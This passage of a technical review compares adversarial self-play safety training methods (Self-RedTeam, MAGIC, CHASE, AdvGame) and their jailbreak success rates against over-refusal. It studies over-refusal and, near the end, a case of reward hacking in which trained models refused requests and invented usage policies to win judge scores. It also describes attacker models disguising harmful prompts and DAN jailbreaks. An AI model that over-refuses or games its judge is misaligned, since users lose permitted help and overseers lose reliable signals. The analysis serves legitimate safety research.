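| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The gate made all four agents safer but usually led them to complete fewer tasks, while optional advice made two of them less safe. The agents asked for advice in only 25% to 47% of tasks. When they did, they changed their action around nine times in ten, but safety improved in at most a fifth of cases. The gate used 6.3 times as many tokens as no help, and on simulated household tasks it raised the rate of confirmed safe success for only one of the four agents.

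These agents weren't trained to use the predictions, and the predictor wasn't trained to be useful to them. WaltzRL trains the conversation agent to use feedback and the feedback agent to make its feedback useful. The feedback agent also responds whenever it detects a fault, whether or not the conversation agent would have asked. The results therefore don't contradict each other, but they suggest that adding an adviser to an already trained agent may achieve little.

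Zhao and colleagues then altered the gate's feedback to test whether its content mattered. For Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5. Inverting the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7, because an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. This resembles the result with true labels in the WaltzRL experiments. In both cases, a crude signal that something was wrong prevented much of the harm, but completing the user's task depended on the content of the feedback.

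## Does training against an attacker make a model refuse too much?

A model can learn to handle a fixed set of training prompts and still fail on new ones, so some researchers train an attacker that keeps rewriting prompts to find new mistakes. The defending model may then learn to refuse anything that looks like an attack. When the attacker also rewrote harmless prompts, the share of harmless but jailbreak-like prompts that ordinary chatbots answered usually fell by only one to six percentage points. But some versions of the same systems refused about half of these prompts.

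### One round of the game

In Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues first released in June 2025 and presented at the ICML conference in 2026, one model plays both roles. A round goes like this:

1. The training program picks a seed prompt, a plainly worded request that is either harmful or harmless. One harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and a harmless one asks for a program that reads public government files.
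2. The model, acting as the attacker, reasons in private and rewrites the seed. A harmful request should stay harmful but become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should stay harmless but look suspicious.
3. The model, acting as the defender, sees only the rewritten prompt. It also reasons in private before it answers.
4. WildGuard labels whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The program turns these labels into a reward for each role and updates the model on both.

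Half of the seeds go to the defender without rewriting, so it trains on equal numbers of plain harmful, rewritten harmful, plain harmless and rewritten harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues include the harmless seeds because a defender that met only harmful prompts could win every round by refusing.

The defender's reward is the weighted sum of the harm and refusal terms, and the attacker's reward is the negative of that sum. The attacker therefore gains from needless refusals as well as from harmful answers. With both weights at 1, the attacker's reward rises from −2 to +2 when it elicits harmful help and from −2 to 0 when it elicits a needless refusal.

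One model plays both roles and learns from opposite rewards, so the program calculates a separate baseline for each role. Suppose the defender earns 2, 2, 2 and −2 in four rounds, so the attacker earns −2, −2, −2 and 2. With a shared baseline, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, so every win gets an advantage of +1 and every loss gets −1. With separate baselines, the attacker's one success gets about +1.7 and each of its failures gets about −0.6. Rare successes count for more, and an output no longer gets a high advantage just because its role usually wins.

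### Keeping the seed's intent

An attacker can upset the balance between harmful and harmless prompts by changing what a seed asks for. Suppose the defender gives harmful help on 30% of harmful prompts and refuses 10% of harmless ones. With both weights at 1, a harmful prompt earns the attacker 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.8 on average, and a harmless one earns it −0.9 × 2 = −1.8, so the attacker would gain 1.0 by turning a harmless seed into a harmful request. If it did this every time, the defender would see few disguised harmless prompts and could learn to refuse everything that looked disguised.

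Self-RedTeam discourages this with a revision reward. The attacker earns $r_{\text{revision}}$ if the rewritten prompt gets the same label as the seed, and loses that amount otherwise. Changing the label therefore lowers the attacker's reward by $2r_{\text{revision}}$, so in this example $r_{\text{revision}}$ has to be above 0.5. Even with such a reward, an attacker may drift from the seed's intent. When Liu and colleagues trained one against a fixed defender, the share of rewrites that kept the intent fell to about 60%.

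MAGIC, from Wen and colleagues, has no revision reward. Its instructions tell the attacker to keep the intent, but the attacker's reward is only the defender's reward with the sign reversed, plus a term for correct formatting. The training settings put the harm weight at 1 and the refusal weight at 0.5, and the refusal term depends on the original seed. Leaving out the formatting term, the attacker earns:

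| Seed | Rewritten prompt | Defender's reply | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Still harmful | Refusal | −1.5 |
| Harmful | Still harmful | Harmful help | +1.5 |
| Harmful | Now harmless | Answer | −0.5 |
| Harmless | Still harmless | Answer | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Still harmless | Refusal | −0.5 |
| Harmless | Now harmful | Refusal | −0.5 |
| Harmless | Now harmful | Harmful help | +0.5 |

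An attacker that keeps the harmful intent and succeeds with probability $a$ earns $3a - 1.5$ on average. When $a$ is below 1/3, the attacker earns more by removing the harm, as long as the defender answers. Removing the harm would encourage over-refusal, because the defender earns 1.5 for refusing the now harmless prompt and only 0.5 for answering it. Turning a harmless seed into a harmful request also earns the attacker at least as much as keeping it harmless.

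MAGIC's defender still answered most harmless prompts, so this kind of drift probably wasn't common. One likely reason is that the attacker first learned from examples of faithful rewrites. A longer training run with this reward would need a check that rewrites keep the original prompt's intent.

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into the attacker's main reward by multiplying a score for getting past the defender by a score for how fully the reply meets the original request. An attack that scores 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second gets a reward of 0.09, whereas averaging would give it 0.5. But CHASE's attacker works only from harmful requests, so this check doesn't produce any harmless practice prompts.

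### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified version of their game. The defender's reward $r$ is −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one, with a bare refusal earning 0. The attacker gets the opposite. If $\pi_D^*$ is the defender's strategy at equilibrium, then for every prompt $y$,

$$r(y, \pi_D^*(y)) \ge 0$$

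The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose some prompt draws an unsafe reply from the defender at equilibrium.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average reward to −1. The attacker can't gain by switching strategy at equilibrium, so the defender's average must already be −1.
3. The defender could refuse everything and earn at least 0. It would therefore gain by switching, so this wasn't an equilibrium.

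A defender that always refuses also satisfies the theorem's conclusion, because every refusal is safe. It can also be part of an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker always sends a harmful prompt to which no reply earns more than a refusal. The defender can't improve on refusing, and the attacker can't gain by sending something else, since every prompt gets a refusal worth 0. This defender would refuse every harmless request if anyone sent one, so the theorem doesn't rule out over-refusal. Liu and colleagues also note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

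The reward used in training has extra terms, which Liu and colleagues interpret as limits on the strategies each player may use. One limit is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and they state that the theorem still applies. But step 3 of the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this limit forbids. The proof would work with a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every harmless one, but this requires assuming that such a defender is available, when producing one is the purpose of the training.

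### A stricter equilibrium

Wen and colleagues use a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They point out that a Nash equilibrium guarantees safety only on average if the defender's replies are random. Suppose the attacker always sends one harmful prompt, which the defender refuses. On a second prompt that the attacker never sends, the defender gives a safe and useful reply worth 1 60% of the time and a harmful one worth −1 40% of the time. The second prompt's average is 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to switch to it, and the defender loses nothing by handling it badly. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't subgame-perfect, because the defender could do better on the second prompt.

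The proof of MAGIC's theorem starts from the fact that, for every prompt, some refusal or safe fallback earns at least 0. The best reply therefore earns at least 0 too. If the defender sometimes gave a reply that earned less than the best one, it could raise its average by giving the best reply instead. Every reply it gives must therefore earn the maximum, which is at least 0.

This proof doesn't depend on what the attacker does. It holds for any defender that replies optimally to every prompt, however it learned to do so, so evidence for training an attacker has to come from experiments.

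The theorem's definition of safety also includes needless refusals, which earn 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 with MAGIC's weights. At equilibrium, however, the defender must answer a harmless prompt, because answering earns 1.5. This prevents needless refusals only if the defender can tell that the prompt is harmless. Suppose the wording leaves a probability $p$ that the prompt is harmful, and answering a harmful prompt always does harm. Under the formula for the added terms, an optimal defender refuses when $p$ exceeds 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1/4, so it would refuse a group of identical-looking prompts even if 70% of them were harmless.

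### Self-RedTeam's results

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender alone on fixed prompts. The table shows results on WildJailbreak's test sets of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble them. Both methods include the same added fine-tuning. The last row is for a version of Llama that had its refusals removed before training.

| Model | ASR: untrained | Fixed prompts | Self-play | Lookalikes answered: untrained | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
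|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 98.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 99.2% | 89.4% | 80.6% |

Self-play led to fewer harmful answers than fixed prompts in every row, but also to slightly more needless refusals. For the four ordinary models, the increase was at most 1.9 percentage points, or about five prompts out of 250. One such difference could easily be chance, but all five models refused more safe prompts with self-play than with fixed prompts. On XSTest, the four ordinary models answered 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points more safe prompts after self-play than before any training.

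The last model's compliance fell much further, to 80.6%. It refused almost nothing at first and had to learn when to refuse from the game alone. Its results also had a wide spread across eight saved versions, about 7 points either side of the average.

### Hidden reasoning and the added fine-tuning

The ordinary Llama model refused far more when it answered without reasoning first:

| Training | ASR on jailbreaks | Lookalikes answered | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval |
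|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 98.4% | 92.4% | 24.7% |
| Self-play without reasoning | 2.4% | 52.8% | 98.5% | 23.3% |
| Self-play with reasoning | 14.0% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 17.7% |
| Self-play with reasoning and fine-tuning | 21.4% | 93.6% | 94.9% | 21.4% |

The full method regained 40.8 points of compliance, 32.4 from hidden reasoning and 8.4 from the fine-tuning. Each step also let more jailbreaks succeed. The version without reasoning seems to have learned to refuse almost anything worded like a jailbreak, which made it very safe on real jailbreaks. It still answered 98.5% of XSTest's prompts, so testing on XSTest alone would have missed this over-refusal.

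Liu and colleagues added the fine-tuning to protect the quality of ordinary conversation. It uses 30,000 harmless prompts, half of them from WildJailbreak, with answers from the model as it was before the game. They also had that original model write reasoning that could have led to each answer, then trained the new model to imitate both the reasoning and the answer. This gives the new model thousands of extra examples of answering harmless requests, so it isn't surprising that over-refusal also fell.

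Reasoning mattered much less for the Qwen models. With self-play and no fine-tuning, reasoning raised the smallest model's compliance on lookalikes from 89.2% to 94.8%, but changed the other two models' compliance by only about a percentage point. In MAGIC, requiring the defender to reason increased over-refusal. Qwen2.5-7B answered at most 70.0% of XSTest's prompts when it had to reason, compared with 94.5% without reasoning. Wen and colleagues therefore require only the attacker to reason. Whether reasoning helps probably depends on the model and how well it could reason before training.

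### What MAGIC's attacker contributes

MAGIC first trains its attacker on examples of rewritten prompts, both harmful and harmless. It then alternates, updating the defender for 15 steps while the attacker stays fixed, and then the attacker for 15 steps while the defender stays fixed. Wen and colleagues removed parts of this method to see what each contributed:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR | Lookalikes answered | XSTest answered | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | Lookalikes answered | XSTest answered |
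|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 65.9% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Plain prompts, no game | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 7.3% | 51.2% | 96.4% |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 2.8% | 68.0% | 74.4% |
| Learning attacker, no prior examples | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 4.1% | 84.0% | 87.6% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 28.1% | 95.6% | 96.4% |

Two of the attack success rates are uncertain. A second table in the paper gives 2.4% rather than 12.7% for Qwen without the game, and the main results give 14.7% rather than 28.1% for Llama with the full method.

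When trained on plain prompts without the game, the defender refused half of the lookalikes but answered nearly all of XSTest's prompts. In the main text, Wen and colleagues mention training only on plain harmful prompts, but in the appendix they mention plain harmless ones too. The high XSTest score fits the appendix better, since a model trained only on harmful prompts would probably refuse many of XSTest's alarming-sounding questions. If the appendix is right, plain harmless prompts aren't enough to prevent over-refusal, and the defender also needs harmless prompts that look like attacks.

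The full method answered the most lookalikes of the four trained versions but was the least safe on jailbreaks. On Qwen, it gave harmful answers to 11.8 more jailbreaks per hundred than the version whose learning attacker had no prior examples, and it refused 9.2 fewer lookalikes per hundred. If a chatbot received 200 jailbreaks and 9,990 harmless lookalikes a day, choosing the full method would mean about 24 more harmful answers and 919 fewer needless refusals. That is a good exchange only if one harmful answer is less bad than about 39 needless refusals. With the Llama figures in the table, the break-even point is about 24 refusals.

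In the ablation, the Qwen defender refused 50.4% of lookalikes when it was trained on plain prompts without the game, compared with 3.2% under the full method. That is a large improvement if needless refusals matter much at all, but the ablation doesn't show that a well-prepared attacker makes a defender better in every respect.

### Should the attacker and defender share a model?

Wen and colleagues argue that a shared model performs worse because training it to both attack and defend pushes the same parameters in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues shared the parameters because a second model would need much more memory, and because a model that attacks itself can find its own weaknesses rather than those of a separate opponent. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed prompts when neither included fine-tuning, but it needed no extra GPU memory.

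Sharing did cause one visible problem. Llama's safety training carried over into its role as attacker, and 25.3% of the rewrites that Liu and colleagues sampled from it were refusals, compared with at most 0.11% for the Qwen models. Only half of the seeds go through the attacker, so if Llama refused at this rate throughout training, about one in eight of the defender's practice prompts would have been a refusal message.

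Using two models doesn't solve this problem by itself. Wen and colleagues also found that an ordinary Llama often refused to rewrite harmful prompts, so they began with supervised examples. Separating the models doesn't by itself protect compliance either. In Wen and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B, a defender trained as a separate model against an unprepared attacker answered 87.6% of lookalikes, while Self-RedTeam's shared model answered 98.0%. The separate defender was much safer, with an attack success rate of 8.0%, compared with 44.2% for the shared model.

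No published comparison changes only whether the roles share parameters. MAGIC and Self-RedTeam also use different reward weights, optimisation methods and judges, and MAGIC sets the KL penalty to zero. Any of these could explain part of the difference.

### The cost to ordinary answers

MAGIC's side effects were greatest on the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-14B. The success rate of jailbreaks fell from 58.3% to 7.6%, but compliance also fell, from 100% to 94.4% on harmless lookalikes and from 93.6% to 88.8% on XSTest. The model's AlpacaEval score fell from 38.1% to 31.0%, and its accuracy on GPQA's science questions fell from 38.1% to 33.7%. The AlpacaEval scores of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and the Llama model changed by less than one percentage point.

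Self-RedTeam had a different weakness, in following precise instructions. On IFEval, the share of prompts that Llama followed fell from 77.3% to 69.3%, even with the added fine-tuning, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 80.4% to 74.3%. Training on fixed prompts with the same fine-tuning gave similar scores (68.1% and 74.6%), so the attacker probably didn't cause the loss. MAGIC, which doesn't make its defender reason in a special format, lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by only about two points and raised Llama's.

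Other defences can cause far more over-refusal. Liu and colleagues also tested LLM-LAT, a form of adversarial training that doesn't use a learning attacker. It made Llama very safe on most tests, but it cut compliance on XSTest from 92.4% to 0.4%.

### Training the defender on harmful prompts alone

Some systems leave harmless prompts out of the game. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use one model for both roles and start every round from one of 5,000 harmful goals. A judge scores the reply from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full harmful help), and the rewards are

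$$r_{\text{defender}} = \frac{5 - \text{score}}{4} \qquad r_{\text{attacker}} = \frac{\text{score} - 1}{4}$$

A defender that refuses every prompt always earns the maximum reward of 1. With this training, the attack success rate (ASR) on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 38.6–94.5% to 1.3–3.0% across six attack methods. But ASR doesn't measure whether the defender can still recognise harmless requests.

CHASE tries to restore helpfulness after reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, its defender sees about 800 plain harmful prompts and 800 successful rewrites. Complying earns 0, while refusing earns 0.55 plus up to 0.45 for explaining the refusal well and pointing to safe information. Markasserithodi and colleagues left out harmless prompts because the model already answered them well, so the rewards would have varied too little to give GRPO much training signal. This is reasonable at the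 start of training, but if the model later began to refuse harmless prompts, their rewards would start to vary and could correct the mistake. A second stage then fine-tunes the defender on its best refusals and on answers to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

The defender refused none of 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions that it hadn't trained on, but it answered only 44.4% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts:

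| Kind of safe prompt | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with a second, violent meaning | 44% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Safe contexts, such as games and fiction | 8% |

Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that this pattern is an acceptable tradeoff because real jailbreaks often use fiction and role-play. That may justify some refusals of fictional requests, but it doesn't explain why the defender refused three-quarters of the figurative prompts, since a figure of speech isn't a fictional scenario. A simpler explanation is that the harmless training examples were too easy. The defender learned from them to answer ordinary instructions but got no practice with safe requests that sound dangerous.

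CHASE made the model safer. The researchers tested it with five attack methods that they hadn't used in training and scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how convincing and specific its harmful content was. The average fell from 0.479 to 0.272 after one round of attacker and defender training, to 0.162 after two and to 0.115 after three. When they trained the defender on prompts from an existing attack method instead of CHASE's attacker, the average fell only to 0.342. They report over-refusal only for the first round. By then, the defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, had dropped from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. The later rounds may have made the problem worse, because each one trains the defender to refuse more kinds of prompt.

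### Rewarding safe alternatives

Another way to discourage refusals is to reward safe, helpful replies more highly. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator in turn. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a bare refusal and +1 for a safe and helpful reply. This gives it a reason to offer useful guidance instead of always refusing, even though the game uses only harmful seeds. The evaluator learns the three categories from labels decided by a majority vote of several other models.

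After ten rounds of training, the attack success rate against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, two sets of harmful requests. Its scores on mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following changed by about a point or less. Tan and colleagues suggest that rewarding helpful replies protected these abilities.

However, none of the listed tests measures over-refusal, and the reward could teach a subtler form of it. On harmful prompts, the defender learns to give safe guidance instead of what the user asked for. If it did the same with a harmless question that sounded dangerous, the evaluator might still label the reply safe and helpful, but it would count as a refusal under XSTest's rules.

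## Should the attacker's reward be the exact opposite of the defender's?

The two rewards don't have to be exact opposites. An attacker that gains whenever the defender does badly can win by provoking gibberish, which teaches the defender little about jailbreaks. AdvGame removes this incentive by giving each player its own score. It made two models much safer, but one of them then refused 30% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The other model kept most of its safety gain when its attacker stopped learning, so the attacker's exact reward probably matters less than how the defender is trained.

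*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus et al., 2025; presented at ICML 2026) introduced AdvGame, in which the attacker and defender start from the same model but have separate weights. As in Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites harmful and harmless seed prompts, and the defender receives only the rewritten prompt.

### The gibberish problem

Suppose a judge scores the defender's reply to a harmful request from 0 to 10, and gives 0 to both harmful help and unreadable text. In a zero-sum game, the attacker then earns the same reward for either reply. In the table below, the defender's scores follow AdvGame's instructions to its judge. The scores in the last column, for how fully the reply complies, are invented.

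| Reply to a harmful request | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 4 | −4 | 1 |
| Safe alternative answer | 9 | −9 | 1 |

Suppose disguising a request gets harmful help from the defender 20% of the time, while sending confusing symbols gets gibberish 50% of the time. In all other cases, the defender gives a safe alternative. In the zero-sum game, the attacker earns an average of 0.8 × −9 = −7.2 with the disguise and 0.5 × −9 = −4.5 with the symbols, so it learns to send symbols. If the attacker has its own score instead, it earns an average of 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 with the disguise and 0.5 with the symbols, so it learns to disguise requests.

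Self-RedTeam's zero-sum game has a milder form of this problem. Its classifier would presumably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. With both weights at 1, provoking gibberish on a harmful prompt would then raise the attacker's reward from −2 to 0, while provoking a harmful answer would raise it to +2. Training would favor gibberish only if it were much easier to provoke than a harmful answer. Paulus and colleagues argue against a zero-sum version of AdvGame but don't test one.

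### What each player earns in AdvGame

| Seed | The defender earns points for | The attacker earns points for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe alternative answer | Getting the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Complying | Getting the defender to avoid the request |

The second row discourages the defender from offering safe alternatives to everyone. If the defender responds to a harmless question about smashing a piñata by giving tips on decorating one, it loses points and the attacker gains them.

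Under the judge's instructions for harmful seeds, a bare refusal scores 3 to 5 points and a good redirection scores 8 to 10. A reply that redirects the user but leaks "minor operational details" scores 6 or 7, more than a refusal. In one example, where the user requests a cake recipe, a vague reply that mentions an oven at around 180°C gets 6 and the full recipe gets 0. The leak doesn't matter for a cake, but a single temperature could be the useful part of an answer about explosives, and the defender would still earn more for giving it than for refusing.

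A separate judge checks whether the attacker's rewrites are faithful to the seed, which the attacker's instructions define differently for harmful and harmless seeds. For a harmful seed, any answer to the rewrite must also answer the seed, so the rewrite has to ask for at least as much. For a harmless seed, any answer to the seed must also answer the rewrite, so the rewrite can't ask for anything more. A rewrite that follows the rule for its seed stays in the same category, harmful or harmless.

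### Learning from pairs of answers

AdvGame's main version uses comparisons instead of numerical rewards:

1. To train the defender, the program samples two answers to the same rewritten prompt. The judge reads them side by side and scores both, and the one with the higher score wins.
2. To train the attacker, the program samples two rewrites of the same seed and one answer to each. The judge decides which rewrite did better.
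3. The program makes the winner more likely relative to the loser.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. For the defender, the loss that training tries to reduce is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one, $\pi$ is the current model's probability for an answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. AdvGame sets $\beta$ to 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If each token of a 200-token winner becomes 10% more likely and the loser doesn't change, the inner logarithm is 200 × log 1.1, or 19, and the loss falls to 0.14. The strength of the update also falls,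 from 0.5 to 0.13, so pairs the model already ranks correctly have less influence.

An averaged copy of each model generates the prompts and answers. After each update, the copy keeps 95% of its old weights and takes 5% from the current model. About half of the copy comes from the last 14 versions, so each model faces an opponent that changes gradually.

### What the equilibrium argument assumes

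Paulus and colleagues derive the equilibrium of an idealised game in roughly these steps:

1. Treat each model as an unrestricted table, with a freely chosen probability for every possible answer to every prompt. The average reward is then a linear function of those probabilities.
2. Subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. This makes the objective strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere and has only one peak.
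3. The defender therefore has exactly one best strategy for each prompt. Given that strategy, the attacker's problem has the same form, so the attacker has exactly one best strategy too.

In a version where the players maximise their chance of winning a comparison, each player competes against another copy of itself. Sion's minimax theorem then shows that an equilibrium exists.

The KL penalty makes the solution unique. Without it, if two answers were equally good, any mixture of them would be optimal. With the penalty, the best strategy keeps them in the starting model's proportions. But the penalty also leaves some probability on every answer the starting model could give, including harmful ones. The result shows that there is a single equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that the defender is safe there.

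Strong concavity doesn't carry over to a trained network, because changing one weight alters the answers to many prompts at once, so each probability can't be set separately. The objective can have many peaks as a function of the weights, and training may stop at a poor one.

The KL penalty doesn't carry over directly either. The loss includes it only through the ratio between the two sampled answers' probabilities. Both answers can become less likely while this ratio grows, and the lost probability may go to answers the judge has never evaluated. If one kind of answer wins every time, the loss also keeps falling as the ratio grows, so the penalty never limits the ratio. Paulus and colleagues also tried IPO (identity preference optimisation), which reduces this second problem by giving the log ratio a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$, or 5 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

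A further gap bears directly on over-refusal. The equilibrium defender's strategy depends on the original seed and its label, but the real defender has to infer from the rewritten prompt whether the request is harmful. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the prompts with a certain wording come from harmful seeds. Avoiding the request wins every comparison on those, and complying wins on the rest. The DPO loss is then lowest when

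$$\text{odds of avoiding} = \text{starting odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10. If $p$ is 0.6, the odds of avoiding the request rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that originally complied 90% of the time would then avoid the request 87% of the time. If $p$ is 0.4, it would almost always comply. The model therefore switches between complying and avoiding close to $p = 1/2$, as it does under WaltzRL's reward. Because a comparison records only which answer won, a developer can't make harmful answers count for more by raising their penalty. Changing the mix of seeds would be one way to move the threshold.

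### Safer models, and many more refusals from Llama

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on WildJailbreak's plainly worded requests, both harmful and harmless. GPT-4o judged the test replies for harm.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 6.4% |
| ASR, HarmBench with jailbreaks | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
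| ASR, WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 2.1% |
| ASR, DAN | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| Lookalikes answered, WildJailbreak | 100% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 69.9% |
| Safe prompts answered, XSTest | 82.4% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 88.0% |
| MMLU | 71.8% | 71.8% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5% | 61.3% | 33.6% | 41.0% |

DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a set of jailbreaks in which the user typically asks a model to play a character with no rules. In Arena-Hard, a judge compares answers to ordinary but difficult prompts.

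Paulus and colleagues describe the effect on harmless prompts as "slightly decreased compliance". That is a fair description of Qwen, but Llama's refusal rate on harmless lookalikes rose from 1.2% to 30.1%. If a chatbot received 200 jailbreaks and 9,990 harmless lookalikes a day, the trained Llama would give about 104 fewer harmful answers and 2,887 more needless refusals. This trade-off is worthwhile only if one harmful answer is worse than about 28 needless refusals for Llama, or about 5 for Qwen.

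The problem doesn't appear on XSTest, where Llama's compliance went up. It probably arose because the attacker's harmless prompts didn't resemble those in WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues describe such a mismatch between training and test prompts. They suggest adding varied harmless prompts built like jailbreaks, which they had left out to study the game by itself.

AdvGame isn't unusual in this respect. Three other defences in the paper, all built on the older Llama-3-8B, answered 11.2%, 48.4% and 68.0% of the same lookalikes. AdvGame is clearly weaker against DAN prompts, though, as 42.0% of them succeeded against it and at most 1% against any of those three. The paper's Self-RedTeam version of Llama answered 72.8% of the lookalikes, but Paulus and colleagues trained that model themselves from the public code. Self-RedTeam's own researchers had reported 93.6% for their version, though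 more jailbreaks succeeded against it.

### The averaged copy mattered most

Paulus and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time on Qwen:

| Version | WildJailbreak ASR | HarmBench ASR | DAN ASR | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 69.6% | 31.6% | 36.3% | 55.5% |
| Full method (DPO) | 8.5% | 4.7% | 10.3% | 61.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 16.6% | 5.1% | 15.0% | 61.8% |
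| Judge scores each answer alone | 30.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% | 56.3% |
| No averaged copy | 49.5% | 19.9% | 25.0% | 60.6% |
| IPO in place of DPO | 7.8% | 4.7% | 13.0% | 64.4% |
| GRPO in place of DPO | 22.3% | 14.9% | 31.7% | 51.5% |

Removing the averaged copy hurt safety the most, followed by having the judge score each answer alone. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without averaging, the model overfits to its own recent changes. This benefit seems specific to preference losses. With GRPO, sampling from an averaged copy raised ASR on WildJailbreak from 22.3% to 55.6%, possibly because GRPO's updates work best on answers from the current model or one very close to it.

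The fixed attacker was trained only to produce output in the right format, with no reward for successful jailbreaks. ASR on WildJailbreak still fell by 53.0 points, compared with 61.1 under the full method, so 87% of the improvement didn't require a learning attacker. A better reward for the attacker might still help with prompts unlike those in these tests, but it can't account for most of AdvGame's gains here. The ablation table has no figures for harmless prompts, so it doesn't show which part of the method affected over-refusal.

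Comparing the GRPO version with Self-RedTeam is the closest available test of separate scores against a zero-sum game. The GRPO version had an attack success rate of 22.3% on WildJailbreak, while Paulus and colleagues measured 41.1% for Self-RedTeam on the same model. But the two systems also differ in whether the players share weights and in how the judge scores replies, so the rewards alone may not explain the gap.

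### Does comparing answers stop models from fooling the judge?

The single-answer ablation is a fairly clean test of pairwise judging because training still used a winner and a loser, but the judge scored them separately. The result may have been worse because separate scores are noisy. A judge that gives the same answer 6 points on one reading and 8 on another will often rank two similar answers wrongly. Reading both answers together makes it easier to apply one standard. Paulus and colleagues instead suspect reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. They don't claim that pairwise judging is always better. In the GRPO version, it improved safety but noticeably reduced usefulness.

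Evidence from other kinds of training is mixed. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) found that a pairwise reward model was more accurate than one that scored single answers, and it credits pairwise training with less reward hacking on a large in-house model. But its method compared each new answer with a known correct one, and AdvGame has no such reference. A pairwise judge's verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. *J1* (2025) points out that a judge that sees one answer at a time does not have this problem.

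Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show that judging can fail badly even with a strong judge. They trained small models on ordinary instructions, using rewards from judges trained to imitate a much larger one. When the judge gave its score without reasoning first, the models' rewards kept rising while their scores from the larger judge fell. When the judge reasoned first, the larger judge's scores rose too, because the models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment praising the refusal. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

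This is an extreme case of over-refusal, and it won in side-by-side comparisons, so seeing two answers together doesn't protect a judge from a persuasive refusal. Arena-Hard also relies on a judge, so AdvGame's higher scores on it are weak evidence of better answers. Its unchanged MMLU scores are better evidence that training did little damage to general knowledge.

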